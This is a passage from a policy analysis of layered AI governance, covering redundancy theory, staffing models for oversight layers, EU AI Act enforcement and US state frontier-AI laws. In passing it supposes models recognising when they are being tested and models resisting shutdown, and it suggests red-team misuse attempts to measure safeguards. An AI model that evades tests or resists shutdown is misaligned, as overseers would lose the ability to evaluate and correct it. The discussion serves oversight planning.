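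More layers cannot remove the common-cause cases, so with the same ceiling, at least 2% of all dangerous cases would get through however many layers the authority ran. The authority might be able to halve the common-cause share to 5% by making two layers rely on different tests or experts. It would then let through about 3.8% of dangerous cases, the same improvement as hiring about 40 more people. Dung and Mai draw a similar conclusion for research, arguing that a less reliable method that fails for different reasons can deserve more money than a better one that shares the weaknesses of existing methods.

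### When one agency leaves the work to another

Unlike braking circuits, people also change their behaviour when they know that somebody else is doing the same job. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, modelled this with game theory. A political leader chooses how many agencies to give a task, and each agency has its own policy aims and decides how hard to work. If several agencies would all benefit from a result that any of them could produce, each has a reason to leave the work to another, so several agencies can achieve less than one.

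Ting argued that having several agencies do the same task can help a leader whose aims differ from theirs, because the leader then depends less on any one of them. This duplication helps less if even one agency largely shares the leader's aims, and it can be unnecessary if the leader can take the job away from an agency that performs badly. A government with that power over its AI regulator would have less need of a second regulator for the same layer. It might still want further layers, because Ting's argument is about duplicating one task, and testing a model is a different task from verifying a cloud customer.

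The best-known warning about adding protectors concerns nuclear sites. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, US officials and experts called for more guards at nuclear plants. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, argued that more guards could reduce security for three reasons. Each guard might work less hard, expecting others to act, which Sagan called social shirking. People who felt better protected might take more risks (overcompensation). An extra guard might also be working for the attackers.

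Sagan compared the traitor to a fire in an aircraft engine. A spare engine helps if another one stops, but it can also catch fire and bring down the plane. Suppose each engine has a 1% chance of stopping and a 0.1% chance of a fatal fire. The chance of disaster is about 1.1% with one engine and 0.21% with two, but it rises to 0.3% with three because the added risk of fire outweighs the benefit of another spare. New layers of AI governance could add risks in the same way. For example, every office that keeps records of how to get dangerous help from a model is another place someone could steal them from.

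Sagan illustrated shirking with a force in which one guard has a 75% chance of stopping an attack, and each additional guard makes every guard 15 percentage points less effective. Two guards at 60% each would stop 84% of attacks, but five would stop only 56%, and six would stop none. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that the collapse comes from subtracting a fixed amount each time. If each new guard instead made the others 15% less effective than before, the chance of stopping an attack would peak at about 92% with five guards and then decline slowly. With a 5% loss, that chance would soon approach 100%. Nobody had published data showing which of these curves was right.

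The same assumption greatly changes the results of the worked model. Suppose each added layer makes every layer stop 15% fewer cases, because its staff rely on the others. With 160 staff, a system of two or three layers would let through just under 12% of cases, and one of four layers would let through 15%. These are all still better than the 20% that a single layer lets through, but the gain from spreading is much smaller than before. If the reduction were only 5% per added layer, three layers would let through 4.7%, slightly less than four layers would.

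Bunn also listed ways extra guards could make each other more effective. Some guards at US plants had told interviewers that they would probably run from an attack because they expected to be outgunned, and a larger force might give them a reason to stay. More guards also make it possible to require two people for any critical task, so that a traitor could not act alone. Governance layers might help each other too. For example, a tester might learn from a cloud provider's records that people are using a model in a way the tests never covered.

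Adding people quickly causes its own problems. Bunn reported some evidence that after 2001 plants made existing guards work longer hours, shortened training and checked recruits less carefully. A government that tried to staff several new layers of AI governance in the same year could expect similar trouble.

*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) put Sagan's three reasons into a computer simulation. Managers in the simulation kept hiring guards while security was below their target, but their capacity to supervise the guards stayed the same. As the force grew, infiltrators got in more easily. Security rose at first and then fell before reaching the target, so the managers hired still more guards. Of the three problems, only infiltration made security fall by itself. Shirking wasted effort and made infiltration more damaging, while overcompensation left the system more exposed to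 it.

Those results come from a simulation without field data, so they follow from its assumptions. The fixed supervision is the useful part for AI governance, because an authority that adds layers will need people to check the new teams' work and decide who handles what. The 160 staff in the worked model include nobody with that job.

### Preparing before the need is clear

The figures so far assume that every layer is ready to work. In practice an authority must decide whether to pay for a layer before it knows that it will need one. A simple rule is to prepare if

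p × g × h > c′

Here p is the yearly chance that the existing layers fail in a way the new one would have prevented. The authority would then need g months to get the new layer working, and h is the harm done in each of those months. The yearly cost of keeping the layer ready is c′, which is measured in the same units as the harm and is unrelated to the ceiling c.

Suppose that an unprepared authority would need 18 months to get ready, that each month of delay would cause 2 units of harm, and that staying ready uses resources worth 5 units a year. If the yearly chance of failure is 20%, the expected harm from being unprepared is 0.2 × 18 × 2 = 7.2 units a year, which is more than 5, so preparing is worthwhile. At 10%, the expected harm is 3.6 units, so waiting is better. The break-even point is about 14%. Two people who agree about everything else could therefore reach opposite conclusions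 if one thinks failure is twice as likely as the other does.

Eighteen months would be quick for anything that needed an international treaty, since the Kyoto Protocol took more than seven years to enter into force after countries adopted it. A longer delay makes preparation more attractive. With a delay of 36 months, the same authority should prepare even if the chance of failure is only 10%.

The rule assumes that the layer will work when the authority needs it, which the critics doubt. If there is an even chance that the prepared design will be useless, the benefit at a 20% yearly risk falls from 7.2 to 3.6, and preparation is no longer worthwhile. This is some reason to study feasibility first, because a study that showed which designs could work would raise the value of everything the authority built afterwards.

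As a middle course between full readiness and waiting, the authority could do only the set-up work. It would write the tests, obtain the legal powers and sign agreements with cloud providers, but leave most of its staff where they are. With 160 staff, it could put ten people on each of three new layers and keep 130 on the model layer. The share of dangerous cases getting through would rise only from 20.0% to 20.2%, because the model layer is so close to its ceiling that losing 30 people barely weakens it.

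Preparing the other layers would help if the model layer weakened. Suppose its ceiling fell from 0.8 to 0.4, perhaps because models had become good at recognising tests. An authority with no other layers ready would let through 60% of cases until it had built some. One that had already set up the other layers could immediately reassign its people, putting 40 on each of the four layers, and let through about 4%.

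A small authority cannot set up another layer with so little loss. If it had 40 staff, it would let through 38% with all of them on one layer, but 49% if ten of them were setting up another layer that sat idle. Running both layers would lower that only to 47%. On these numbers, preparing early mainly suits authorities that already have enough staff or can get new money for it.

Partial preparation can be worthwhile even when full readiness is not. Suppose covering only the set-up costs takes 2 units a year instead of 5 and cuts the delay from 18 months to six. At a 10% yearly chance of failure, the 12 months saved are worth 0.1 × 12 × 2 = 2.4 units, slightly more than the 2 units spent. Full readiness would still take more units than it saved, and it becomes better than partial preparation only when the yearly chance of failure exceeds 25%.

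Dung and Mai recommend something similar for training AI. If models began to resist being shut down, developers would benefit from having another training method in reserve that made this less likely. The reserve would have to be usable, though. Agreements lapse and trained people leave, so an authority that paid to set up a layer and then neglected it might have to pay much of the set-up cost again after a few years.

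### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that every dangerous case passes through every layer, but many would not. Someone who runs an open-weight model on a home computer, for example, never deals with a cloud provider. If half the cases instead passed through only one layer and half through only another, an authority with 160 staff would let through 60% of all cases by guarding one route and 22% by splitting its staff between the two. Splitting would already be slightly better with 40 staff. Layers that cover different routes are therefore worth supporting at smaller budgets than layers that check the same cases, although a case that one layer misses will not be checked by another.

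The model also treats staff as interchangeable. If cloud providers ran a layer with their own staff, it would use little of the authority's budget. A staff of 160 might include far fewer people who could test models or agents.

The model also leaves out false alarms. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1984) analysed organisations whose decision makers sometimes choose bad projects and reject good ones. Each governance layer can make both kinds of mistake. If each layer independently blocked 5% of harmless uses, four layers would block 19% and eight would block 34%. A doctor or security researcher repeatedly refused by several systems might reasonably think the extra protection was not worth it.

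Companies would bear costs that the authority's budget does not show. *Bureaucratic redundancy and administrative burden* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied partnerships between the Chinese government and private contractors, and found that contractors' compliance costs tended to be higher where government bodies duplicated one another. AI companies might likewise face higher compliance costs if separate authorities ran the layers than if one authority ran them all with a single set of forms.

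The worked model omits some benefits of adding layers, such as the chance for layers to learn from each other. Landau argued, in a passage quoted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021), that an organisation with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts" could not detect its own errors. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable* (2022) gives an example from space launches. The US Defense Department was paying more than $400 million for an average launch, and had little way of knowing that this was too much until SpaceX offered one for under $100 million. Similarly, a team that tested AI products could reveal something the model testers had missed, which could help them improve.

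The fixed ceiling of 0.8 doesn't account for differences between attackers or for their improvement over time. Bunn objected to measuring guards by a fixed percentage of success for a similar reason: a force that can beat three attackers may be helpless against ten. A layer might stop nearly all careless amateurs but hardly any state-backed hackers, and its ceiling could fall as more capable tools became widely available, even if its staff stayed the same.

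Bunn thought the argument about guards needed data, and that mock attacks could supply some. US nuclear plants already held exercises in which people posing as attackers tried to get past the guards, using equipment much like laser tag. AI testers could similarly stage the same misuse attempts against a model's safeguards, a product built on the model, and a cloud provider's checks. Recording which attempts got past each layer would give a first estimate of the ceilings and of how often the layers fail together.

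## The EU AI Act: many layers legislated together

The EU has tried something like the approach in the worked model. In 2024 it adopted the AI Act, a single law that created duties for AI models and the systems built on them, and divided enforcement between the European Commission and authorities in all 27 member states. Much of this work has run late. The delays support the critics of new layers only if the number of layers caused them.

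### Four sets of rules

The Act bans nine AI practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, according to the European Commission's online guide, *AI Act*. It also regulates high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams, decides who gets a loan or assists in robotic surgery. Their makers must meet requirements for data, documentation, human oversight and robustness.

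Developers of general-purpose models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3, must document how they trained them. If a model poses systemic risk, its developer must also test it and assess the dangers. In *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, written for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 高 (2026) explains that the Act's transparency duties apply to chatbots and AI-generated content, and depend on a company's role. The maker of an image generator must put a machine-readable mark in its output, while a shop that uses AI cameras to read customers' emotions must put up a notice.

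| Rules | Who enforces them | When they apply |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | Mostly national authorities | Eight bans since February 2025, a ninth since December 2026 |
| High-risk systems | Mostly national authorities, with independent certifiers for some products | December 2027 or August 2028, postponed from August 2026 or August 2027 |
| General-purpose models | The Commission's AI Office | Since August 2025, with enforcement since August 2026 |
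| Transparency | Mostly national authorities | Since August 2026 |

Only the Act's rules for general-purpose models are model-level governance; the rest apply to AI systems and their uses. The Act does not set up separate layers for cloud providers or societal resilience, and in November 2025 the Commission still had to develop a strategy for agents. The Act therefore tests two layers and many authorities, and can't show what would happen if a government prepared all six layers at once.

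The two layers work very differently. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, describes the national layer. Suppose a company wants to sell AI software for surgical robots. Europe's standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, first have to turn the Act's broad requirements into technical standards that an engineer can check the software against. A notifying authority in each member state approves independent certifiers, which the Act calls notified bodies, and one of them assesses the software before it goes on sale. Once it is on sale, a market surveillance authority can demand documents, evaluate the product and fine the company.

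A country may divide these jobs further. The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes a French plan under which the data protection authority would supervise the widest range of high-risk systems, including those used in employment and border control. The financial supervisor would also supervise some high-risk systems, while consumer protection officials and the media regulator would watch for manipulative AI.

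A single authority, the AI Office within the Commission, oversees general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model and, in extreme cases, order a developer to withdraw it. The Commission can fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*).

### What happened to the timetable

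Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities and a single point of contact. Marcelin found that in March 2026, seven months after the deadline, the Commission's list of contacts covered eight of the 27 member states. This may slightly understate how many had chosen authorities, since a government could choose one before telling the Commission.

Some countries were still not ready when the transparency duties began in August 2026. B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reports that the Danish government had not decided which authorities would supervise these duties. The chair of Denmark's Data Ethics Council pointed out that someone who found an unlabelled deepfake had no real way to complain. Other countries were further along. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that governments compared their experience of market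 surveillance and of enforcing the bans at a November meeting of the AI Board, which has a representative from each member state.

The standards were late too. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology firms, published a *Joint Letter* warning that most of the standards would not be ready when the high-risk duties began. Without standards, a company has to guess what the law requires, and a certifier has no agreed criteria for assessing the product.

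In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a package of amendments that would change the Act's deadlines. The Commission gave three reasons: member states had been slow to name authorities, there were too few approved certifiers, and the standards were missing. Legislators agreed to postpone the duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, by a year, to 2 August 2028.

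Changing the dates also used up political attention. The Council, which represents the member states, adopted its position on 13 March 2026, and two parliamentary committees adopted theirs five days later (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). Negotiations between the institutions had not begun, and the high-risk duties were still due to start in less than five months, so companies had to prepare for duties that legislators were trying to postpone.

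The rules for models kept to their timetable. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers, reports that the requests were more complex than their title, "Simple request for information", suggests. Developers of models with systemic risk also received questions about how they test and manage those risks. Forkast reports that more than 30 developers received requests, but gives the date as 29 August.

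The Commission issued no fines in the first month, but that is weak evidence of how well it enforces the Act. Christoph compares the AI Office with the Commission team that enforces the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. That team opened proceedings against several large platforms soon after its powers began, and none of those early cases led to a fine within a year. Uuk reports that by late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail about their recent safety incidents, although the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release.

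Asking developers questions takes the fewest resources of any of the AI Office's powers. Developers do most of the work, and the office then has to decide whether to believe their answers. In November 2026, three civil-society organisations and a group of researchers and legislators complained in an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They wanted the EU to be able to check those declarations, for example by verifying test results, which would take many more skilled people than sending a questionnaire.

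### How many people the AI Office has

Shortly before the enforcement powers began, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit responsible for the most advanced models had 36 staff. Later reports put the figure at about 40, but the unit did not necessarily grow, because the Commission had already given a slightly higher number before Stan's article appeared. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, telling a member of the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, of whom over 40 worked in its safety unit. Most of those 40 had technical backgrounds.

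If the office wrote to about 30 developers, its safety unit has little more than one staff member for each. Evaluating one frontier model could occupy several staff members for weeks. The office also has some outside help from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, announced in the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The Commission appointed them two months before the powers began.

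The best-known target is 160 staff by 2030, about four times the present safety unit. Christoph traces it to a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models alone. The Czech site AI Founders, in *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), attributes the same demand to an open letter from eight think tanks and dozens of experts. CERNAI, a research centre at the University of Pavia, describes a letter to the Commission's leaders from signatories including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They call on the Commission to make full use of its powers over models with systemic risk.

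The target covers only part of the office, which Forkast put at roughly 165 people in August 2026. Most of those people do other work, such as writing guidance or promoting the use of AI.

Money alone does not seem to be the obstacle. The Commission's budget for the Omnibus allots about €4.9 million in 2027 for 48 contract staff and seconded experts, about €101,000 each. At that rate, 120 more people would cost about €12 million a year. Experienced model testers would probably cost more, but even at IFP's figure of $350,000 for each American tester, 120 would cost $42 million. The EU can afford that, but it would still have to find the people.

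The EU AI Office has struggled to hire staff. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, from autumn 2025, found that the office's job advertisements offered salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, when technical staff at leading AI companies could earn millions. Applicants must be EU citizens, and hiring takes so long that some accept other jobs while they wait. The office had more than 125 staff at the time and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, for a total of about 160. The following June it had only a little over 140.

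### Did too many layers cause the delays?

Critics who say the AI Act spreads resources too thin have some good evidence. Transformer counts well over 100 responsibilities for the AI Office. In its Omnibus proposal, the Commission said the office's staff were "fully allocated" and acknowledged that member states had trouble finding specialists for their own authorities. The Commission was also preparing twelve sets of guidelines, most of them about high-risk systems. One set will include a template for assessing a system's effects on fundamental rights, and a year later the Commission was still collecting comments on the draft.

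The UK's AI Security Institute, which concentrates on advanced models, grew faster than the EU's AI Office, but this does not show that the EU would have hired more testers if it had regulated only models. According to Transformer, the institute had about 250 staff in August 2025, about 90 of them technical, although the UK had no comparable law to enforce. It began with £100 million, more than double the AI Office's funding, and could pay above normal civil service rates and hire people of nearly any nationality. Any of these advantages might explain its faster growth.

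Lobbying may also explain the delays. In July 2025, CGTN (2025) reported that the heads of 44 large companies, including Airbus and Mercedes-Benz, had asked the Commission for a two-year pause, arguing that unclear and overlapping rules threatened Europe's competitiveness. Civil society groups responded in EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025) that the Commission should focus on enforcing the existing rules. According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026), the New York Times later found that fears about competitiveness had slowed the Act's implementation.

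Lobbying and late standards are difficult to separate as causes of the postponement. The law firm Pinsent Masons relayed a report that Virkkunen's decision on postponing the high-risk rules would depend partly on whether the standards were ready. The late standards gave companies a respectable reason to ask for a delay that many wanted anyway. Lobbying may well explain why the EU moved the dates instead of starting with temporary guidance, but it doesn't explain why the standards were late.

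Lobbying also does not explain why the model rules survived. The companies wanted to halt the whole Act, yet the AI Office received its powers over models on the original date. The model rules depended mainly on one office that already existed, whereas the high-risk rules depended on unfinished work by several organisations outside the Commission's control. Companies may simply have lobbied harder against the high-risk rules, which affect far more of them, but the missing standards and authorities made those rules much easier to attack.

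National politics caused delays that had nothing to do with a shortage of AI experts. Denmark's government had introduced a bill to set up supervision of the Act, but the bill lapsed when the country held an election in March 2026. Cancelling the Act's rules for models would not have sped up the bill. The ministry told B.T. that it expected to reintroduce it in the next parliamentary year.

The standards would probably have been late even if the law had covered only high-risk systems, because it would have needed the same standards from the same committees. These committees are made up of outside experts, many of whom work for industry, and the AI Office's model testers could do little to speed them up. Some experts might have had more time if they had not also been advising on the rules for models, but nobody has shown that this delayed the standards.

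The system layer also depended on more organisations, any of which could be late. If the standards bodies, notifying authorities, certifiers and market surveillance authorities each had an 80% chance of being ready on time, and their delays were independent, the chance of all four being ready would be only 41%, however many staff each had. A layer that depends on several organisations therefore needs an earlier start than one that a single office can run. This supports Goemans and colleagues' argument about lead times more than the critics' argument about thin resources.

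Member states had trouble finding specialists mainly because there are so many authorities, and every country has to set up much the same supervision for itself. Thin resources also contributed. In the worked model, setting up a layer took ten people, so 27 separate authorities would need 270 people before they prevented anything. Some of that work would be useful everywhere, and a single authority would have to do it only once.

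The Omnibus partly adopts this remedy by having the AI Office supervise AI systems built by the developer of the underlying model, as well as AI within very large online platforms and search engines. The Commission argued that companies would deal with one regulator and that national authorities could concentrate on the remaining systems. The EU has kept both layers but reduced the number of authorities running one of them.

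### Did the model layer lose staff?

Staffing for the model layer does not appear to have shrunk while the other rules came into force. About six months before the model rules began to apply, Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, wrote that only about 30 of the AI Office's 85 staff worked on implementing the Act. By the summer of 2026 the safety unit alone had 36 to 40 people, which is too few for its task but more than the whole Act had when Voss wrote.

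The Omnibus shows more exactly how many staff another layer needs. The Commission estimated that the AI Office's new duties, mainly supervising systems, would need 53 people. It planned to move 15 from existing work and hire 38. Of those 15, about five would be contract staff with legal and procedural expertise, five would be officials, three would run a sandbox where companies can test new systems under supervision, and two would manage computer systems and administration. Few of these jobs require the ability to test a frontier model, so the two layers seem to draw largely on separate pools of staff.

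*EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026) reported in July 2026 that the AI Office was adding 38 people. This strengthens the critics' objection, because the same number of model testers would have roughly doubled the safety unit. But the Commission requested the posts for the office's new duties and might not have received them for the old ones. It also planned to fund them from an existing programme that promotes digital technology, so in 2027 the cost falls largely on funds for developing and using AI.

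Layers that start with separate resources can still draw on each other's later. The Commission hopes that people who have evaluated a model will use what they learned when they examine products built on it, which would make both layers more effective. But urgent complaints about products could then take up model testers' time. This risk will grow in December 2027, when the first duties for high-risk systems begin. Christoph expects the added responsibilities to make the shortage worse.

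Marcelin notes that the scientific panel's experts advise the AI Office and also help national market surveillance authorities on request. If the 27 countries lack specialists, many will turn to the same 60 people, who serve on the panel alongside their regular jobs.

The Act also places heavy demands on people outside government. It provides for an advisory forum in which companies, academics and civil society groups comment on its implementation. Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency* said that without the forum, much of the discussion took place between the AI Office and the AI Board. Groups without good contacts in Brussels found it difficult to take part, and many had little secure funding to plan their work around. Cihon and colleagues found the same problem with international bodies. The Commission appointed the forum in June 2026, almost two years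 after the Act entered into force.

### ChatGPT under two laws

OpenAI makes both ChatGPT and the models behind it, so under the Omnibus one office supervises both. But the Digital Services Act also applies to ChatGPT. In 2026 the Commission classified ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, the first time that law had covered a language model, according to Leibniz-HBI's *Stricter EU Rules for ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI must therefore assess risks under two laws, and a different team in the Commission enforces each.

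The two laws define "systemic risk" differently. Karathanasis explains in *The Regulatory Interplay Between the AI Act and the DSA* that the AI Act focuses on what a general-purpose model can do and how widely it spreads through other companies' products, while the DSA focuses on risks that arise on the platform. To assess the risk of political manipulation under the AI Act, for example, OpenAI might measure how well a model can write persuasive falsehoods. Under the DSA, it would examine whether people's use of ChatGPT is affecting an election. The two assessments would share some evidence, but neither could replace the other.

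Joan Barata, a legal scholar, had warned in Tech Policy Press that the classification would create "clear overlaps" between the two sets of duties. Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface, whose analysis Uuk summarises, thinks the laws can support each other. The DSA would be the main tool for risks from ChatGPT's design and use, such as those to minors, and the AI Act would cover how OpenAI builds and trains the models. Böswald thinks the main remaining gap is in how the Commission is organised, and recommends that the two teams connect their assessments and develop a shared risk matrix.

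This problem is much easier to fix than disagreement between countries. Two teams under the same commissioner can agree on common definitions without a treaty or a new law, and could let OpenAI submit the same evidence to both. The double burden also falls on a company that can afford it. The DSA's strictest duties apply only to services with very large numbers of users, so a small developer would not face them.

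Some of the overlap may be useful. If the AI Office's tests missed a way of misusing a model, the DSA team might notice it in complaints from ChatGPT's users. That would work only if the DSA team gathered its own evidence instead of relying on OpenAI's AI Act paperwork. But gathering evidence takes people. Il Sole 24 Ore's *The EU’s move* points out that the Commission will have to develop new expertise and methods to apply the DSA to a chatbot, and many of the specialists it needs are the ones the AI Office is already struggling to hire.

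## US states and the federal government: many authorities, few federal rules

The United States has no federal equivalent of the EU's AI Act, so states have written their own rules. Much of the debate is about preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. A federal law can set a ceiling, which stops states from requiring more, or a floor, which sets a minimum and leaves stricter state laws in place. In about a year and a half, the main proposals in Congress went from banning most state AI rules to protecting the strictest ones.

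### From a ten-year ban to a federal floor

In 2025, a budget bill in Congress contained a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), it would have stopped states from enforcing most rules that restricted AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. Legislators shortened the moratorium to five years, but in July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it from the bill.

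President Trump then tried to restrain the states without Congress. An executive order of 11 December 2025 directed the attorney general to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). States with "onerous" laws would also lose access to some federal broadband money. Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, asked for comments on the theory that federal rules already override laws like Colorado's AI Act where they conflict. By late November the courts had not settled the matter.

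The pressure may still have worked in Colorado. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department sued over the state's 2024 act. In May 2026, before any court ruled, the governor signed a replacement that relies mainly on companies giving notice. EPIC complained that it dropped many safety and testing requirements. But Colorado's legislature had amended the act before, so the lawsuits may only have sped up a retreat that had already begun.

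Elsewhere the order deterred few legislators. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that state legislators, including Republicans, had introduced more AI bills than in 2025. Many of these bills were narrower than earlier attempts and dealt with topics such as children's use of chatbots. In Illinois, a safety law for AI developers passed the Senate 52–5 and the House 110–0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

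Meanwhile, proposals in Congress left more and more of the state laws standing.

| Date | Proposal | State laws it would displace |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Moratorium | Most laws restricting AI, for ten years (later five) |
| June 2026 | Great American AI Act (draft) | Laws specifically on developing AI models, for three years |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | New duties on developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reports |
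| November 2026 | FRONTIER Act (revised) | Only laws less protective than the bill |
| December 2026 | SAFE AI Act (draft) and MONITOR Act | No stronger state law |

The June draft was the first serious attempt at a compromise. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the 269-page text with four colleagues, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It paired federal safety duties for developers with a ban on state laws that specifically regulated model development. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, complaining that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". The article itself states that the draft would leave the main state laws on developers in force. The Future of Privacy Forum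 compared the draft with those laws and expects it to affect them more than any others. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thought the preemption clause made it harmful on balance.

Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the preemption clause before introducing the FRONTIER Act in July. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), preemption would now cover only the functions the act itself performed. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, asked Senate leaders for binding federal standards that states could exceed. Trahan's November revision also made federal standards a minimum. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) call it a remarkable political shift that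 none of the three main bills before Congress in December would override stronger state laws.

None of these bills has become law. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

### Three laws from one template

California, New York and Illinois have the most developed rules for frontier developers. All three laws cover developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, and they put the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. All three define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The duties below come from AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible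 AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Some details of the Illinois law come from law firms' summaries.

| Duty or rule | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework on ten subjects | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 |
| Publish a report when releasing a model | Yes | Yes | Yes, partly machine-readable |
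| Summarise risks from the developer's own use of its models | Normally every three months | Normally every three months | Normally every three months |
| Report a critical safety incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Report an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Hire an independent auditor every year | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
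| Give staff an anonymous internal channel for warnings | Yes | No | Yes |
| File ownership details and pay charges | No | Yes, filing every two years | Yes, filing every year |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Authority that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |

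The later laws copied the earlier ones. Governor Kathy Hochul approved New York's first version in December 2025 on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's SB 53, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The final version, which Hochul signed in March 2026, repealed the original article and replaced it with text that often repeats SB 53 word for word. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls the two states' frameworks and transparency reports identical. The wording differs slightly, because New York's law requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each of the ten subjects, from thresholds for dangerous capabilities to the security of model weights.

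Illinois kept California's structure and matched New York's deadline and penalties, and its main addition is the audit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) also lists the anonymous channel for employees as going beyond California, but California's SB 53 already requires one, with the same monthly updates to the employee and quarterly reports to directors.

Lawyers disagree about what to call the result. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe an "emerging patchwork", while Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) finds what is "essentially a national framework". The second description fits the duties better. A developer that sells one model nationwide can publish one framework and meet all three states' deadlines by reporting imminent dangers within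 24 hours and other critical incidents within 72. The states differ mainly in their offices, which each have their own forms, procedures and staff.

### What the differences cost

Some of the duplicated work is easy to count. A large developer will normally send summaries of its internal risks to three state offices four times a year, making twelve submissions where a single authority would need four. One serious incident could require reports to four offices, because Illinois also requires a copy for its attorney general. These reports contain much the same information, so the second takes far less work than the first.

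The total cost of complying with state laws depends heavily on how much states copy each other. Suppose, for illustration, that complying with one state's law takes ten staff at $350,000 each, or $3.5 million a year. If every state wrote its law from scratch, three laws would cost a developer $10.5 million a year, about 2% of revenue for the smallest company subject to the heaviest duties. Fifty would cost $175 million, or 35%. But if 80% of the work for one state also satisfied the others, three laws would cost $4.9 million and fifty would cost $37.8 million, or under 8%. That would still be a heavy burden for a company of that size, though not for one with a hundred times the revenue.

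The cost of fragmentation has to be separated from the cost of regulation itself. The June draft would have required the same kind of framework and release report as the states do, and an audit every six months, while Illinois requires one a year. A developer subject only to the federal rules would have saved some paperwork but paid for more audits. Counting everything companies spend on state laws as a cost of fragmentation would therefore exaggerate the savings from a single standard. Who pays for an estimate also matters, because companies hold most of the data on compliance costs and have an interest in making those costs look high.

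The calculation of compliance staff also omits any harm the laws prevent, and the delay and legal advice that come from not knowing whether a federal law will soon displace them. It covers only a handful of rich developers, while state laws on hiring software or chatbots can reach far smaller companies, as the abandoned Texas bill would have done. Those companies have smaller sales over which to spread the cost of legal advice.

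### Who would enforce the rules

These laws give state offices mostly light work. The offices receive and review incident reports and publish a yearly overview. A report needs little more than a date, a short description and a reason why the incident qualifies. All three laws also require a large developer to follow its own framework, and enforcing this is more demanding. Someone may have to judge whether a company tested a model properly, and then persuade the attorney general to sue. Illinois leaves much of that judgement to the auditor, whom the developer pays, although the payment cannot depend on the result.

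New York has solved part of the funding problem by making large developers pay the full cost of administering the act. If its new office had ten staff at $350,000 each and seven companies split the bill equally, each would pay $500,000 a year. Illinois also charges fees, but California's law does not. Fees do not increase the number of people who understand frontier models, however, and the states will be recruiting from the same small group as the federal testing centre.

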